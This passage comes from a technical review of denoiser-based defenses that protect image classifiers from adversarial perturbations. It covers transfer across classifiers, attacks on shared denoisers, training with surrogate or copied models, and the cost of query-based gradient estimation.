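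L = L_feature + 0.01 L_pixel + 0.005 L_critic

where L_feature is the average absolute difference between VGG's responses to the cleaned and original images, and L_pixel is the pixel error. L_critic comes from another network that learns to tell cleaned images from originals, which rewards the denoiser for restoring realistic texture. The researchers needed only 25,000 unlabelled photographs.

Naseer and colleagues chose the layer of the guide with transfer in mind. Perturbations that disrupted the middle of VGG fooled other networks more often than perturbations aimed at its first or last layers. They suggest that early layers respond only to simple patterns, while late layers are too closely tied to the guide's own labels. Their design should therefore fit its guide less tightly than that of Liao and colleagues, who used the last layers. Training still needed the guide, since it did not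 reach a useful result without the feature term. A version of the denoiser trained on random noise instead of attacks also failed against the transferable attacks.

The researchers then tested one trained denoiser on three tasks. They put it in front of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, which classifies images, and Mask R-CNN, which finds objects in a picture and marks their outlines. The attacks came from a generator, a network that produces perturbations, trained against Inception v3 for the classification test and against a ResNet-152 for the other two. All the attacks were oblivious, meaning they were made without taking the denoiser into account.

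| Task | Clean, no denoiser | Clean, with denoiser | Attacked at 16/255, no denoiser | Attacked at 16/255, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy, %) | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| Object detection (precision score) | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Outlining objects (precision score) | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

On the two Mask R-CNN tasks, the denoiser recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost to the attack, although neither its guide nor its loss was related to those tasks. It also lowered scores on clean images by 5.5 points in each task, compared with 2.2 in classification. The drop may be larger because finding and outlining small objects depends more on fine detail, which a denoiser tends to smooth away.

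Reusing a denoiser across tasks is a more demanding test than swapping between two ImageNet classifiers. But Naseer and colleagues did not train a denoiser specifically for Mask R-CNN, so the retained share can't be calculated from these results. We don't know whether a matched denoiser would have scored, for example, 51 or 58 on detection.

### DISCO and pixel error

*DISCO* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) used no guide. Chen and Lu later compared their own denoiser with this pixel-trained one. One part computes a set of features for every pixel, and a small second network predicts each pixel's clean colour from the features around it. Ho and Vasconcelos reasoned that an imperceptible attack leaves a picture's overall content intact, so a denoiser only needs to model what small patches of natural images look like. The whole denoiser has 1.6 million weights, far fewer than most classifiers.

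A classifier still influences DISCO through DISCO's training images. Ho and Vasconcelos attacked a ResNet-18 to make 50,000 pairs of attacked and clean images, then trained DISCO to turn the attacked images into the clean ones. They tested DISCO in front of several classifiers with AutoAttack, which they ran on each classifier without the denoiser. The attack was therefore oblivious to DISCO, but every perturbation targeted the classifier being protected, which avoided one weakness of the 2017 experiment.

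| Images and attack size | Target | Clean accuracy with DISCO | Accuracy under attack with DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 89.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | VGG16 | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.3% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-18 | 68.0% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 75.1% | 69.5% |

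Ho and Vasconcelos conclude that DISCO is "classifier agnostic". The denoiser clearly helps all of these targets, since the undefended WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 both scored 0%. But the ten-point range on CIFAR-10 is not negligible, and oddly, ResNet-18, which supplied the training attacks, did worst on both sets of images. ResNet-18 is a weaker classifier to begin with, which explains some of the gap on ImageNet but not the gap on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was almost identical. Ho and Vasconcelos offer no explanation. They also didn't train a version of DISCO on attacks against VGG16 or the wider networks, so we know that the denoiser works on new targets but not how much performance it lost in the move.

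An attack-trained denoiser transfers less well to adversarially trained classifiers than to ordinary ones. Ho and Vasconcelos put DISCO in front of three adversarially trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and raised accuracy under attack from 35.0% to 50.6%, from 29.2% to 49.4% and from 26.2% to 40.7%. For the best of them, DISCO recovered 54% of the accuracy that the attack had removed, compared with 89% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This is probably because perturbations that fool an adversarially trained network look different from those that fool an ordinary one, and DISCO was trained only on the ordinary kind. If so, reuse depends more on how similar the attacks are than on how similar the network designs are.

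DISCO was also much less effective when the attacker knew about it. Ho and Vasconcelos tested it with BPDA, an attack that runs the real defense but substitutes a simpler function when it computes gradients. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to roughly 47%, judging by the margin they report over earlier defenses. Running the image through five copies of DISCO in a row raised accuracy to 57.8%.

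Those figures may overstate DISCO's robustness. BPDA is meant for defenses that have no usable gradient, but DISCO is an ordinary network, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through it, as Athalye and Carlini did with the 2017 denoiser. The test also targeted only VGG16, so it doesn't compare classifiers under adaptive attack.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chen and Lu offer a reason why pixel-trained denoisers transfer well. Their masked denoiser, which kept most of its effect on ImageNet after training on CIFAR-10, changes clean pictures very little, with about one-eighth of the squared pixel error of the closest diffusion-based denoiser they measured. They argue that large changes can remove details a classifier relies on, and that classifiers and image generators learn to tolerate different changes, because engineers often train classifiers on recoloured and rotated pictures.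 Smaller changes reduce the risk of such a mismatch.

Chen and Lu used only oblivious attacks, so the adaptive test by Dou and colleagues is a better measure of security. Their denoiser, fine-tuned with one WideResNet, kept about half of the benefit of fine-tuning when they moved it to a larger WideResNet. They also moved it without retraining to a ResNet-50, a less closely related design, and describe the transfer to both networks as strong. In 2017, Liao and colleagues' denoisers lost only a few percent of their benefit, but that benefit was measured against having no denoiser, while the later figure covers only the extra gain from fine-tuning. The comparison still suggests that oblivious tests understate how closely a guided denoiser fits the classifier it was trained with.

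### One denoiser as a shared weakness

If many classifiers use the same public denoiser, an attacker can study it once and use the results against all of them. Suppose the attacker has the denoiser D but not the target classifier f. The attacker picks any available classifier g and searches for a perturbation δ that makes g(D(x + δ)) give the wrong label. The target system then computes f(D(x + δ)), so if D is deterministic, f receives the same cleaned image that fooled g.

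The attacker already has a perturbation that survives the denoiser. The attack succeeds whenever f and g both misclassify the same cleaned image, so the remaining question is the familiar one of whether attacks transfer between classifiers. If each target had its own private denoiser, the perturbation would also have to survive a denoiser the attacker had never seen.

The attack's success depends heavily on the limit on perturbation size. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three other ordinary classifiers, with no denoiser involved. At 4/255, projected gradient descent succeeded on the other classifiers only 2.8% of the time, and the best specialized attack reached 14.3%. At 16/255, the best attack from ResNet-50 reached 71.9%, while plain projected gradient descent reached 78.5% when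 computed on an adversarially trained network instead. Differences between classifiers may protect users of a shared denoiser from very small perturbations, but probably not from larger ones.

Naseer and colleagues tested a case close to this scenario. Their attacker knows the denoiser's training data and method but not its weights, so the attacker trains an imitation with a different architecture. They built two such imitations, attached each to a ResNet-152, and computed attacks of size 16/255 through the pair. They sent the attacked images to six other classifiers, all behind the original denoiser. The attacks succeeded 16% to 30% of the time, depending on the classifier and the imitation. Attacks computed on ResNet-152 alone succeeded 48% to 78% of the time on the same six classifiers with no denoiser.

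So the shared denoiser still blocked between about half and three-quarters of the successful attacks. That is better than the argument might suggest, but the attacker had only imitations of the denoiser and took only ten steps. An attacker with the public denoiser's real weights would not have to rely on an imitation having the same weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues did the opposite, keeping one classifier, a ResNet-50, and varying the denoiser. They computed attacks of size 4/255 through a simplified diffusion denoiser that takes three cleaning steps. Because that denoiser is random, they averaged the gradient over five runs at each of 40 attack steps. They attacked 500 images that every system had originally classified correctly, then tested the attacked images on eight other defenses, including a blurring filter, JPEG compression and five diffusion-based denoisers.

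Oblivious attacks succeeded against these eight defenses 16% of the time on average. Attacks built through the simplified denoiser succeeded 79% of the time, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. The attacker never queried any of the eight. Success depended on which denoiser was used to build the attack. When Wang and colleagues used a simple averaging filter, their attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time against four of the five diffusion denoisers. They suggest that an attack built through a weak filter can use patterns that a stronger denoiser removes.

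Their attacker knew the classifier exactly, which makes the attack easier than it would be against a hidden target. But the attack also had to transfer from one denoiser to another, which would be unnecessary if everyone used the same public denoiser. Neither experiment tests one public denoiser, with known weights, in front of many unfamiliar classifiers. The inference that such a denoiser would expose all of them to the same attack is fairly strong at 16/255 but much weaker at 4/255, where attacks seldom transfer between ordinary classifiers.

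Keeping the weights secret may help, as the imitation experiment suggests, but small variations in a known design help less. Ho and Vasconcelos proposed running each image through a random number of DISCO copies so that the attacker could not know how many were used. When the attacker assumed two copies, accuracy was 52% if the defense used two, 55.3% if it used one, and 59.8% if it used three. Wang and colleagues recommend a more basic change, training defenses to have different weaknesses.

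Denoised smoothing avoids this problem within the certified radius, because its guarantee already covers an attacker who has the denoiser's weights.

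## Training on stand-in classifiers when the target is hidden

Training a guided denoiser requires gradients from a classifier, and a hidden target doesn't provide them. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead trained the denoiser with other classifiers whose weights they had. On ImageNet, these denoisers gave almost the same certified accuracy as denoisers trained with the target itself, but on CIFAR-10 their certified accuracy was much lower.

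### The surrogate method

The method has four steps:

1. Choose one or more public classifiers that do the same task as the target. These are the surrogates.
2. Train the denoiser on noisy images with the stability loss, backpropagating through a surrogate. The defender needs neither the target's answers nor human labels.
3. Place the finished denoiser in front of the target.
4. Certify the combination by sending many noisy, denoised copies of each image to the target and counting the labels it returns.

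Training doesn't query the target, but certification queries it many times. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which is a tenth of the number in the original work on randomized smoothing and gives slightly smaller radii.

Because the votes come from the target, a poor surrogate can shrink the certified radius but cannot make a certificate false. For example, at σ = 0.25, if a poor surrogate lowers the winning label's guaranteed share of the votes from 90% to 75%, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.17. The defender will see the poor match in the vote counts before relying on the system.

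### Results on ImageNet

Salman and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers that come with PyTorch: ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. They treated each in turn as hidden and used the others as surrogates. They first trained a denoiser on pixel error for five passes through the data, then fine-tuned it for 20 passes with the stability loss of a single surrogate.

| Hidden target | Radius | No denoiser | Trained with a surrogate | Trained with the target | Retained share of the gain |
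|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.25 | 18% | 42% | 42% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 1% | 26% | 29% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.0 | 0% | 7% | 10% | 70% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.25 | 26% | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.5 | 2% | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 89% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 93% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 86% |

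At every radius up to 1.5, the surrogate-trained denoiser came within four percentage points of the certified accuracy of the one trained with the target. When ResNet-50 was the hidden target, fine-tuning with ResNet-18 gave roughly the same certified accuracy as fine-tuning with ResNet-34.

These shares probably overstate the method's benefit. They measure the gain over using no denoiser, and a denoiser trained only on pixel error, which needs no surrogate, would have produced part of that gain. Salman and colleagues' plots generally show the fine-tuned denoisers outperforming the pixel-trained ones, but their tables have no separate row for pixel training, so the surrogate's own contribution is hard to quantify.

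The denoiser trained with the target was also weaker than it might have been, because Salman and colleagues lacked the resources to train one from scratch with the stability loss on ImageNet. If such a denoiser had reached 42% for ResNet-50 at radius 0.5, the surrogate's 31% would be a retained share of 71%, not 93%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues were able to train from scratch. The hidden target was a ResNet-110, and they trained denoisers with up to 14 surrogates. The table also lists each system's ordinary accuracy, the share of unattacked images it labels correctly.

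| Radius | No denoiser | Trained with surrogates | Trained with the target | Retained share of the gain | Ordinary accuracy, surrogates | Ordinary accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 45% | 56% | 78% | 81% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 20% | 41% | 45% | 68% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 15% | 28% | 54% | 21% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 13% | 19% | 68% | 21% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 77% | 16% | 44% |

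The retained share is misleading at large radii, where it seems to recover. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a system that answered "frog" to every picture would have a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius. At radius 1.5, the surrogate-trained system also certified 10%, and it labelled only 16% of ordinary pictures correctly, which is barely better than always answering "frog". The useful comparisons are at radii 0.25 and 0.5, and at 0.5 more than half of the gain was lost.

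The difference from ImageNet probably comes from training from scratch with the stability loss, which fits a denoiser more closely to the classifier used to train it. This is an inference, since the two sets of experiments also used different images and classifiers.

In all of these tables, Salman and colleagues filled each cell with the best result they had found at that radius, so no single system produced a whole row or column. The noise level alone rules that out. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote establishes a probability of only about 0.9993 for the winning label, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. The limit is 0.38 at σ = 0.12 and 0.80 at σ = 0.25, so the figures for radius 1.0 must come from heavier noise.

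The two denoisers compared in one row may also have used different noise levels. At radius 0.25, the surrogate-trained system had higher ordinary accuracy (81% against 72%) but lower certified accuracy, which suggests that it used less noise. In practice, a defender must choose one noise level and keep it.

Salman and colleagues also chose the best denoiser from several network designs, optimizers and learning rates. The options they list for training from scratch come to 18 combinations at each noise level. For a target that really is hidden, comparing all 18 by certifying 500 test images, at 10,000 copies per image, would take 90 million queries.

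The share of the gain retained on CIFAR-10 also depends on how good the target-trained denoiser is. Zhang and colleagues later trained one for a ResNet-110 using the published recipe and reached certified accuracies of 52% at radius 0.25 and 30% at radius 0.5. Against those figures, the surrogate-trained denoiser retained 85% and 62% of the gain. These shares are probably too high, because they compare the best of many surrogate-trained denoisers with a single run by another team.

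### The number of surrogates

The 14 surrogates for CIFAR-10 included two VGG networks, GoogLeNet, a DenseNet, an EfficientNet, several small networks designed for phones, and six relatives of ResNet. Salman and colleagues compared training with all 14 to training with only one, a WideResNet-28-10.

Using all 14 surrogate classifiers was important for denoisers trained from scratch with the stability loss, especially under heavy noise. For denoisers first trained on pixel error, a single surrogate did about as well as 14. Salman and colleagues therefore used only one surrogate on ImageNet, where each extra classifier would have added a lot of computation.

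They don't test an explanation, but a likely one is that a denoiser trained from scratch with one guide learns patterns that only that guide recognizes. With 14 guides, such patterns no longer help, so the denoiser has to find changes that work for all of them. Pixel pretraining has a similar effect because a short fine-tuning run gives the denoiser little chance to learn patterns specific to one guide.

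The effect of noise fits this account. Under heavy noise the denoiser has to fill in more of its output, which leaves more room for patterns that suit one guide.

More surrogates did not make up for the missing target. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch with 14 surrogates generally worked better than pixel pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but the best surrogate result at radius 0.5 was less than half the result from training with the ResNet-110. At σ = 0.50, pixel training alone did better than the 14-surrogate denoiser at small radii, though Salman and colleagues point out that a defender would use less noise for such radii.

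The finding that one surrogate is enough also comes from a narrow test. The surrogate, WideResNet-28-10, is a wider version of a ResNet, and the hidden target was a ResNet. A single VGG or MobileNet surrogate might have done worse.

### Targets unlike the surrogates

In the ImageNet experiments, the surrogates and targets were all ResNets trained on the same photographs with the same 1,000 classes, and the denoiser was trained on those photographs too. Such similar networks probably respond to many of the same patterns, so the high retained shares reflect a case where the defender has guessed almost everything about the target correctly.

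The CIFAR-10 surrogates had more varied designs, but Salman and colleagues trained them and the target on the same images, for the same number of passes, and with the same random flips and crops. Someone defending a hidden model would rarely know that much about its training. Salman and colleagues' small trial on four commercial services of unknown design provides the best evidence from outside these matched conditions. In that trial, surrogate-trained denoisers generally did at least as well as pixel-trained ones.

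Recent tests have not covered many more classifier architectures. The 2026 transfer test by Dou and colleagues used only convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to captions, often use this design. No published experiment seems to have trained a denoiser with ResNets as surrogates and then used it to certify a vision transformer or a CLIP model. *Beyond Classification* (2025) applies denoised smoothing to large pretrained vision models, but its diffusion denoiser was trained without a surrogate.

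There are reasons to expect a larger loss. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compared eight sets of trained weights for the same transformer design and found that the CLIP versions tended to cope worse with Gaussian noise than versions trained on labelled images. Part of the cause was preprocessing. Software shifts and rescales an image's pixel values by fixed constants before the image enters a network, and the CLIP versions became more robust when they used the Inception networks' constants instead of CLIP's usual ones.

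A CLIP model may be sensitive to leftover noise that had little effect on a ResNet surrogate during training. Two targets with identical designs could also respond differently because their preprocessing differs in a way the defender cannot see.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) treats the wider problem as a covariate shift, meaning that denoised images differ systematically from the clean ones the classifier learned from. Its remedy is to make the classifier tolerate the shift, which is impossible when the target is frozen. The defender can then only hope that the target already tolerates roughly what the surrogate does.

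### When no suitable surrogate exists

Zhang and colleagues objected that, in medicine, a defender may know too little about the target to choose a surrogate. The same objection appears in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023).

The objection is strong where public models are scarce, but it may overstate how much the defender must know. Naseer and colleagues trained their denoiser with an ordinary image classifier as the guide, and it still helped an object detector. This suggests that a guide need not do the target's exact task. But that test used oblivious attacks on everyday photographs, so it is weak evidence about certified accuracy on images such as microscope slides.

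A defender without a surrogate could also make one by sending images to the target, recording its outputs, and training a new network to reproduce them. Security researchers call this model stealing or model extraction and usually study it as an attack. The defender knows the copy's weights, so they can use it to guide a denoiser in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues considered this approach but rejected it, arguing that it takes a very large number of queries even for a task as simple as reading handwritten digits.

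In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022) used a stand-in for a hidden classifier. The target was an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, and they assumed that the defender had neither its weights nor its training images. They used a generator to produce artificial images that the target labelled with high confidence, then trained a ResNet-18 to reproduce the target's answers on those images.

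Their denoiser has two parts. A fixed filter separates the coarse content of an image from its fine detail and discards all but the strongest 16% of the detail, because attacks mostly disturb the rest. A U-Net then restores what the filter removed. They trained the U-Net through the frozen copy with the loss

L = −cos(S(R(x̄)), S(x)) + KL(S(R(x̄*)), S(R(x̄))) + ‖R(x̄) − x‖₁ + ‖R(x̄*) − x‖₁

where S is the copy, R is the U-Net, x is an artificial image, x̄ is the image after filtering, and x̄* is an attacked version after filtering. The cosine term (cos) rewards the copy for responding to the restored image as it does to the original. The KL term penalizes differences between the copy's class probabilities for the attacked and unattacked versions. The last two terms are ordinary pixel error.

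They tested the system with AutoAttack at size 8/255. Like the defender, the attacker could only send queries, so it copied the whole defended system, including the denoiser, and computed the perturbations on that copy. In this table, the attacker's copy was also an AlexNet.

| Defense in front of the AlexNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 8.6% |
| Filter only | 77.9% | 21.3% |
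| Filter and U-Net, pixel error only | 78.9% | 23.8% |
| Filter and U-Net, full loss | 73.8% | 40.6% |

Most of the improvement over the filter comes from the copy's guidance. Adding the copy's two terms to the pixel error raised accuracy under attack by almost 17 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by five. Nayak and colleagues did not train a denoiser with the AlexNet itself, so the share of the possible gain retained with the copy is unknown.

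The defender's copy did not need to match the target's design. When it was an AlexNet like the target, accuracy under the same attack was 36.9%, compared with 40.6% for the ResNet-18 copy. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to size, since larger copies imitate the target more accurately and so give better gradients. A larger copy also helped the attacker, and accuracy fell to 29.5% when both copies were ResNet-18s.

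The method also worked for a larger target. The hidden classifier was a ResNet-34, the defender's copy was a ResNet-18, and the attacker's copy was an AlexNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 27.9% to 56.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.4%.

Copying also helps a defender who sees only the target's top label. Such a defender can hardly estimate gradients but can still train a copy on the labels. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a copying method designed for label-only access, accuracy under one set of attacks was 51.0%, compared with 50.6% for the original method.

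Nayak and colleagues tested against particular attacks and gave no robustness certificates. Their attacker also never had the denoiser's weights, and access to them would probably have allowed a stronger attack.

### The price of a copy

The number of queries needed to copy the target depends mainly on what images the defender has. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used no existing images. Its copies reached 99% of the target's accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of the field, found that copying without data takes on average more than 100 queries per image in the target's training set, or more than 5 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

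Certification also takes many queries. At 10,000 noisy copies per image, 5 million queries would certify only 500 images. A defender who can run denoised smoothing at that scale can probably also make enough queries to copy a small classifier once.

Suitable images reduce the number of queries needed to copy a classifier. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) lists earlier copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers, including one that reached 81.6% accuracy with 100,000 label-only queries and one that reached 88.1% with 20 million queries that returned probabilities. It also reports copying with artificial images in under 2,500 queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate training images. With 5,000 label-only queries, its copies reached 79% and 82% accuracy, compared with 91% and 94% for the targets.

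But the generated pictures had already brought their network to 80.6% accuracy before they sent any queries. So with very few queries, such a "copy" is mostly an independent classifier for the same task. That may be good enough, since Salman and colleagues' surrogates were also independent of the target. But accuracy alone doesn't show how closely a copy matches the target's particular behavior.

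Newer targets may be easier to copy than older ones. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) used a vision transformer to copy indoor-scene classifiers with 2,000 to 20,000 queries. Copies of classifiers built on large pretrained models matched their targets' predictions more often than copies of ResNets did. This partly offsets the worry about ResNet surrogates, because a defender can also use a transformer to copy a transformer-based target.

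Copying works worst in the case Zhang and colleagues worried about. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an attempt to copy an 85.7%-accurate classifier of medical tissue images, using everyday photographs and a different kind of medical image as queries. The copies reached only about 35% to 40% accuracy (the survey's text and table give slightly different figures). If Nayak and colleagues are right that accurate copies make better guides, these would guide a denoiser poorly.

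A real defender may be in a better position than the one in that experiment. A hospital that uses a diagnostic service has its own scans, and it can use the target's predictions as labels to train the copy. It could then train a denoiser through the copy and certify the denoiser with the real target's votes, which would show directly whether the copy was good enough.

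## Estimating the training gradient from queries alone

Zhang and colleagues trained a denoiser with the hidden target itself, rather than a surrogate or a copy, using only the target's outputs for queried inputs. Their most direct version reached only 5% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 30% when they trained with true gradients.

### The missing factor in the chain rule

Write z = D(x + δ) for the denoised image and g(z) = ℓ(F(z), f(x)) for its stability loss. To adjust the denoiser's weights θ, training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this is a product:

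∇_θ L = Jᵀ ∇g(z)

J is a table of how each value in the denoised image changes with each weight of the denoiser. The defender can compute J because they own the denoiser. The other factor, ∇g(z), describes how the loss changes with each value in the denoised image. Ordinary training computes it by backpropagating through the classifier, but query access provides only the classifier's outputs, from which the defender can compute g(z) but not its gradient.

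The defender can estimate the missing factor and keep the rest of the calculation exact:

1. Add noise to a training image and denoise it.
2. Send the denoised image and many slightly altered versions of it to the target. Compute the loss for each and combine the differences into an estimate a of ∇g(z).
3. Treat a as a fixed list of numbers, multiply each number by the matching value of the denoised image, and add up the products.
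4. Backpropagate that sum through the denoiser. The result is Jᵀa, which is the gradient above with the estimate in place of the true factor.

Steps 3 and 4 also avoid storing J, which would have about 4.9 billion entries for a CIFAR-10 image and a denoiser as large as DISCO, with 1.6 million weights.

The defender could skip the chain rule by making small changes to the denoiser's weights and measuring how the loss changes. But this would require estimating one number per weight, and the denoiser has far more weights than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

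Zhang and colleagues also included squared pixel error in their training loss, and the gradient of that term stays exact.

### Random directions

One way to estimate ∇g(z) is to shift the whole image a short distance in a random direction and see how much the loss changes. With q directions, the estimate is

a = (1/q) Σ (d/μ) [g(z + μu_i) − g(z)] u_i

where d is the number of values in the image, each u_i is a random direction of length 1, and μ is the length of the shift. The difference in brackets, divided by μ, is the slope of the loss in that direction. On average, a random direction captures only 1/d of the gradient, so the factor d restores the proper length.

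This takes q + 1 queries because every direction shares the starting value g(z). Without subtracting g(z), the formula would still be valid on average, but *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) notes that the estimate could become arbitrarily large. A variant compares shifts in opposite directions, g(z + μu) and g(z − μu), which takes two queries per direction. Its error is similar, according to *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

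The main error comes from using too few directions. Liu and colleagues give its expected square as proportional to d/q times the squared length of the true gradient, and a smaller μ doesn't remove it. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) found that random directions of fixed length already reach the lowest possible variance for this kind of estimate as μ shrinks, so changing the random distribution isn't an easy way to reduce the error either.

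A short calculation shows how poor the estimate is for a CIFAR-10 image with q = 192. Suppose the loss is linear over the distance μ, and write G for the true gradient. Each difference then equals μ(u_i · G), so

a = (d/q) Σ (u_i · G) u_i

The average of a is G, and the average of its squared length is ‖G‖²(d + q − 1)/q. The cosine of the angle between a and G is therefore about

√(q/(d + q − 1)) = √(192/3,263) ≈ 0.24

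The cosine of 0.24 is this report's own calculation. It corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees between the estimate and the true gradient. A cosine of 1 would mean they point in the same direction, and 0 would mean they are at right angles. The estimate is also about four times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all the extra length is random error. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, 192 directions would give a cosine of only 0.04.

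Training can still work when the cosine is low, because the errors for different images are independent and partly cancel over many images and updates. However, the denoiser must learn in smaller steps and take more of them. For convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* shows that estimates from one random direction need at most d times as many steps as true gradients. By that rule, estimates from 192 directions would need up to 16 times as many steps for a CIFAR-10 image. Training a denoiser is not a convex problem, so this figure is only a rough guide.

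### One value at a time

The defender can also change each value in the image separately:

a = Σ ([g(z + μe_i) − g(z)] / μ) e_i

Here e_i is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so each query changes one colour value of one pixel. The sum runs over all d values. Each component is measured separately, so the estimate has no random error, and Liu and colleagues give its squared error as proportional to dμ². If the classifier returns precise scores, a small μ makes the estimate nearly exact.

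The drawback of measuring every value is the number of queries. A single update takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, about 16 times as many as the method with 192 random directions, and 150,529 for an ImageNet image. As images get larger, the random-direction method needs more updates, while measuring every value needs more queries per update.

Zhang and colleagues considered the value-by-value method impractical on full images and tested only random directions on them. They could use the value-by-value method only after adding an autoencoder, which cut the number of components to estimate from 3,072 to 192.

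### The failure of the direct method

The target was a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the same architecture that Salman and colleagues had treated as hidden. Zhang and colleagues put a DnCNN denoiser in front of it and trained with noise of σ = 0.5 and shifts of μ = 0.005. The table's cosines are calculated from the formula above, and its accuracies are the ones Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Source of the gradient | Expected cosine | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 0.75 |
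|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random directions | 0.08 | 19.50% | 3.89% | 0.60% | 0.03% |
| 100 random directions | 0.18 | 41.38% | 18.05% | 4.78% | 0.32% |
| 192 random directions | 0.24 | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% | 0.30% |
| Backpropagation | 1 | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% | 11.87% |

With 192 directions, the system certified fewer images at radius 0.5 than the 10% it would have certified by giving every image the same label. Using surrogates, Salman and colleagues had reached 20% at that radius without querying the target during training, although theirs was the best result from many runs.

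Increasing the number of directions from 20 to 100 helped a great deal, but then nearly doubling it added less than half a point at radius 0.5. If that trend continued, a few hundred more directions would not close the gap.

Slow learning may partly explain the direct method's poor results. To keep training stable with such noisy gradients, Zhang and colleagues cut the initial step size to a tenth of the one they used for their improved method. They don't mention training for longer to compensate. The direct method might have done better with several times as many passes through the data, but it would also have needed several times as many queries.

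Errors in the estimated gradient may also have undone much of what the denoiser learned from the pixel term. Training on pixel error alone needs no queries and clearly beats using no denoiser, yet the direct method's 5.06% is hardly better than the 3% that Salman and colleagues reported for a ResNet-110 with no denoiser. Zhang and colleagues did not include a denoiser trained only on pixel error in their comparison, which would have shown whether the noisy gradient did harm.

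The estimate's cosine with the true gradient doesn't fully explain the certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on STL-10, whose photographs have nine times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, using 576 random directions and a ResNet-18 as the target. The expected cosine there is only 0.14, but the direct method reached 9.58% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 21.61% for true gradients. That is 44% of the accuracy with true gradients, while on CIFAR-10 it was 17%. True gradients also gave weaker results on STL-10, which has few labelled images, so the direct method had less accuracy to lose.

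The direct method was more useful on a smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues defended a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from incomplete measurements. These images have 784 values, so 192 directions give an expected cosine of 0.44. Under an attack of L2 length 1, the reconstruction error was 0.346 with no denoiser, 0.217 with a denoiser trained directly from queries and 0.168 with one trained on true gradients. The query-trained denoiser gave 72% of the error reduction that the one trained on true gradients did, but it raised the error on unattacked images from 0.112 to 0.197.

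### The query bill

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With 192 directions and one shared starting value, each image takes 193 queries, so one pass through the data takes 9.65 million. Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch for 600 passes, which comes to 5.79 billion queries.

Commercial prices roughly indicate what that would cost an outside customer. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed label detection at $0.0010 per image for the first million images in a month, falling in stages to $0.00025 beyond 35 million. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed $1.50 per 1,000 images, falling to $1.00 beyond 5 million a month. The table assumes that the defender pays for each run within one month, which gives the largest discount.

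| Training on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Cost at AWS prices | Cost at Google Cloud prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 192 directions | 9.65 million | $7,000 | $12,100 |
| 20 passes, 192 directions | 193 million | $61,700 | $195,000 |
| 600 passes, 192 directions | 5.79 billion | $1.46 million | $5.79 million |
| 600 passes, every value separately | 92.2 billion | $23.1 million | $92.2 million |

The 20-pass row corresponds to the short fine-tuning that Salman and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes, which would take 1.93 billion queries. These figures are illustrative, since neither service classifies images into CIFAR-10's ten classes.

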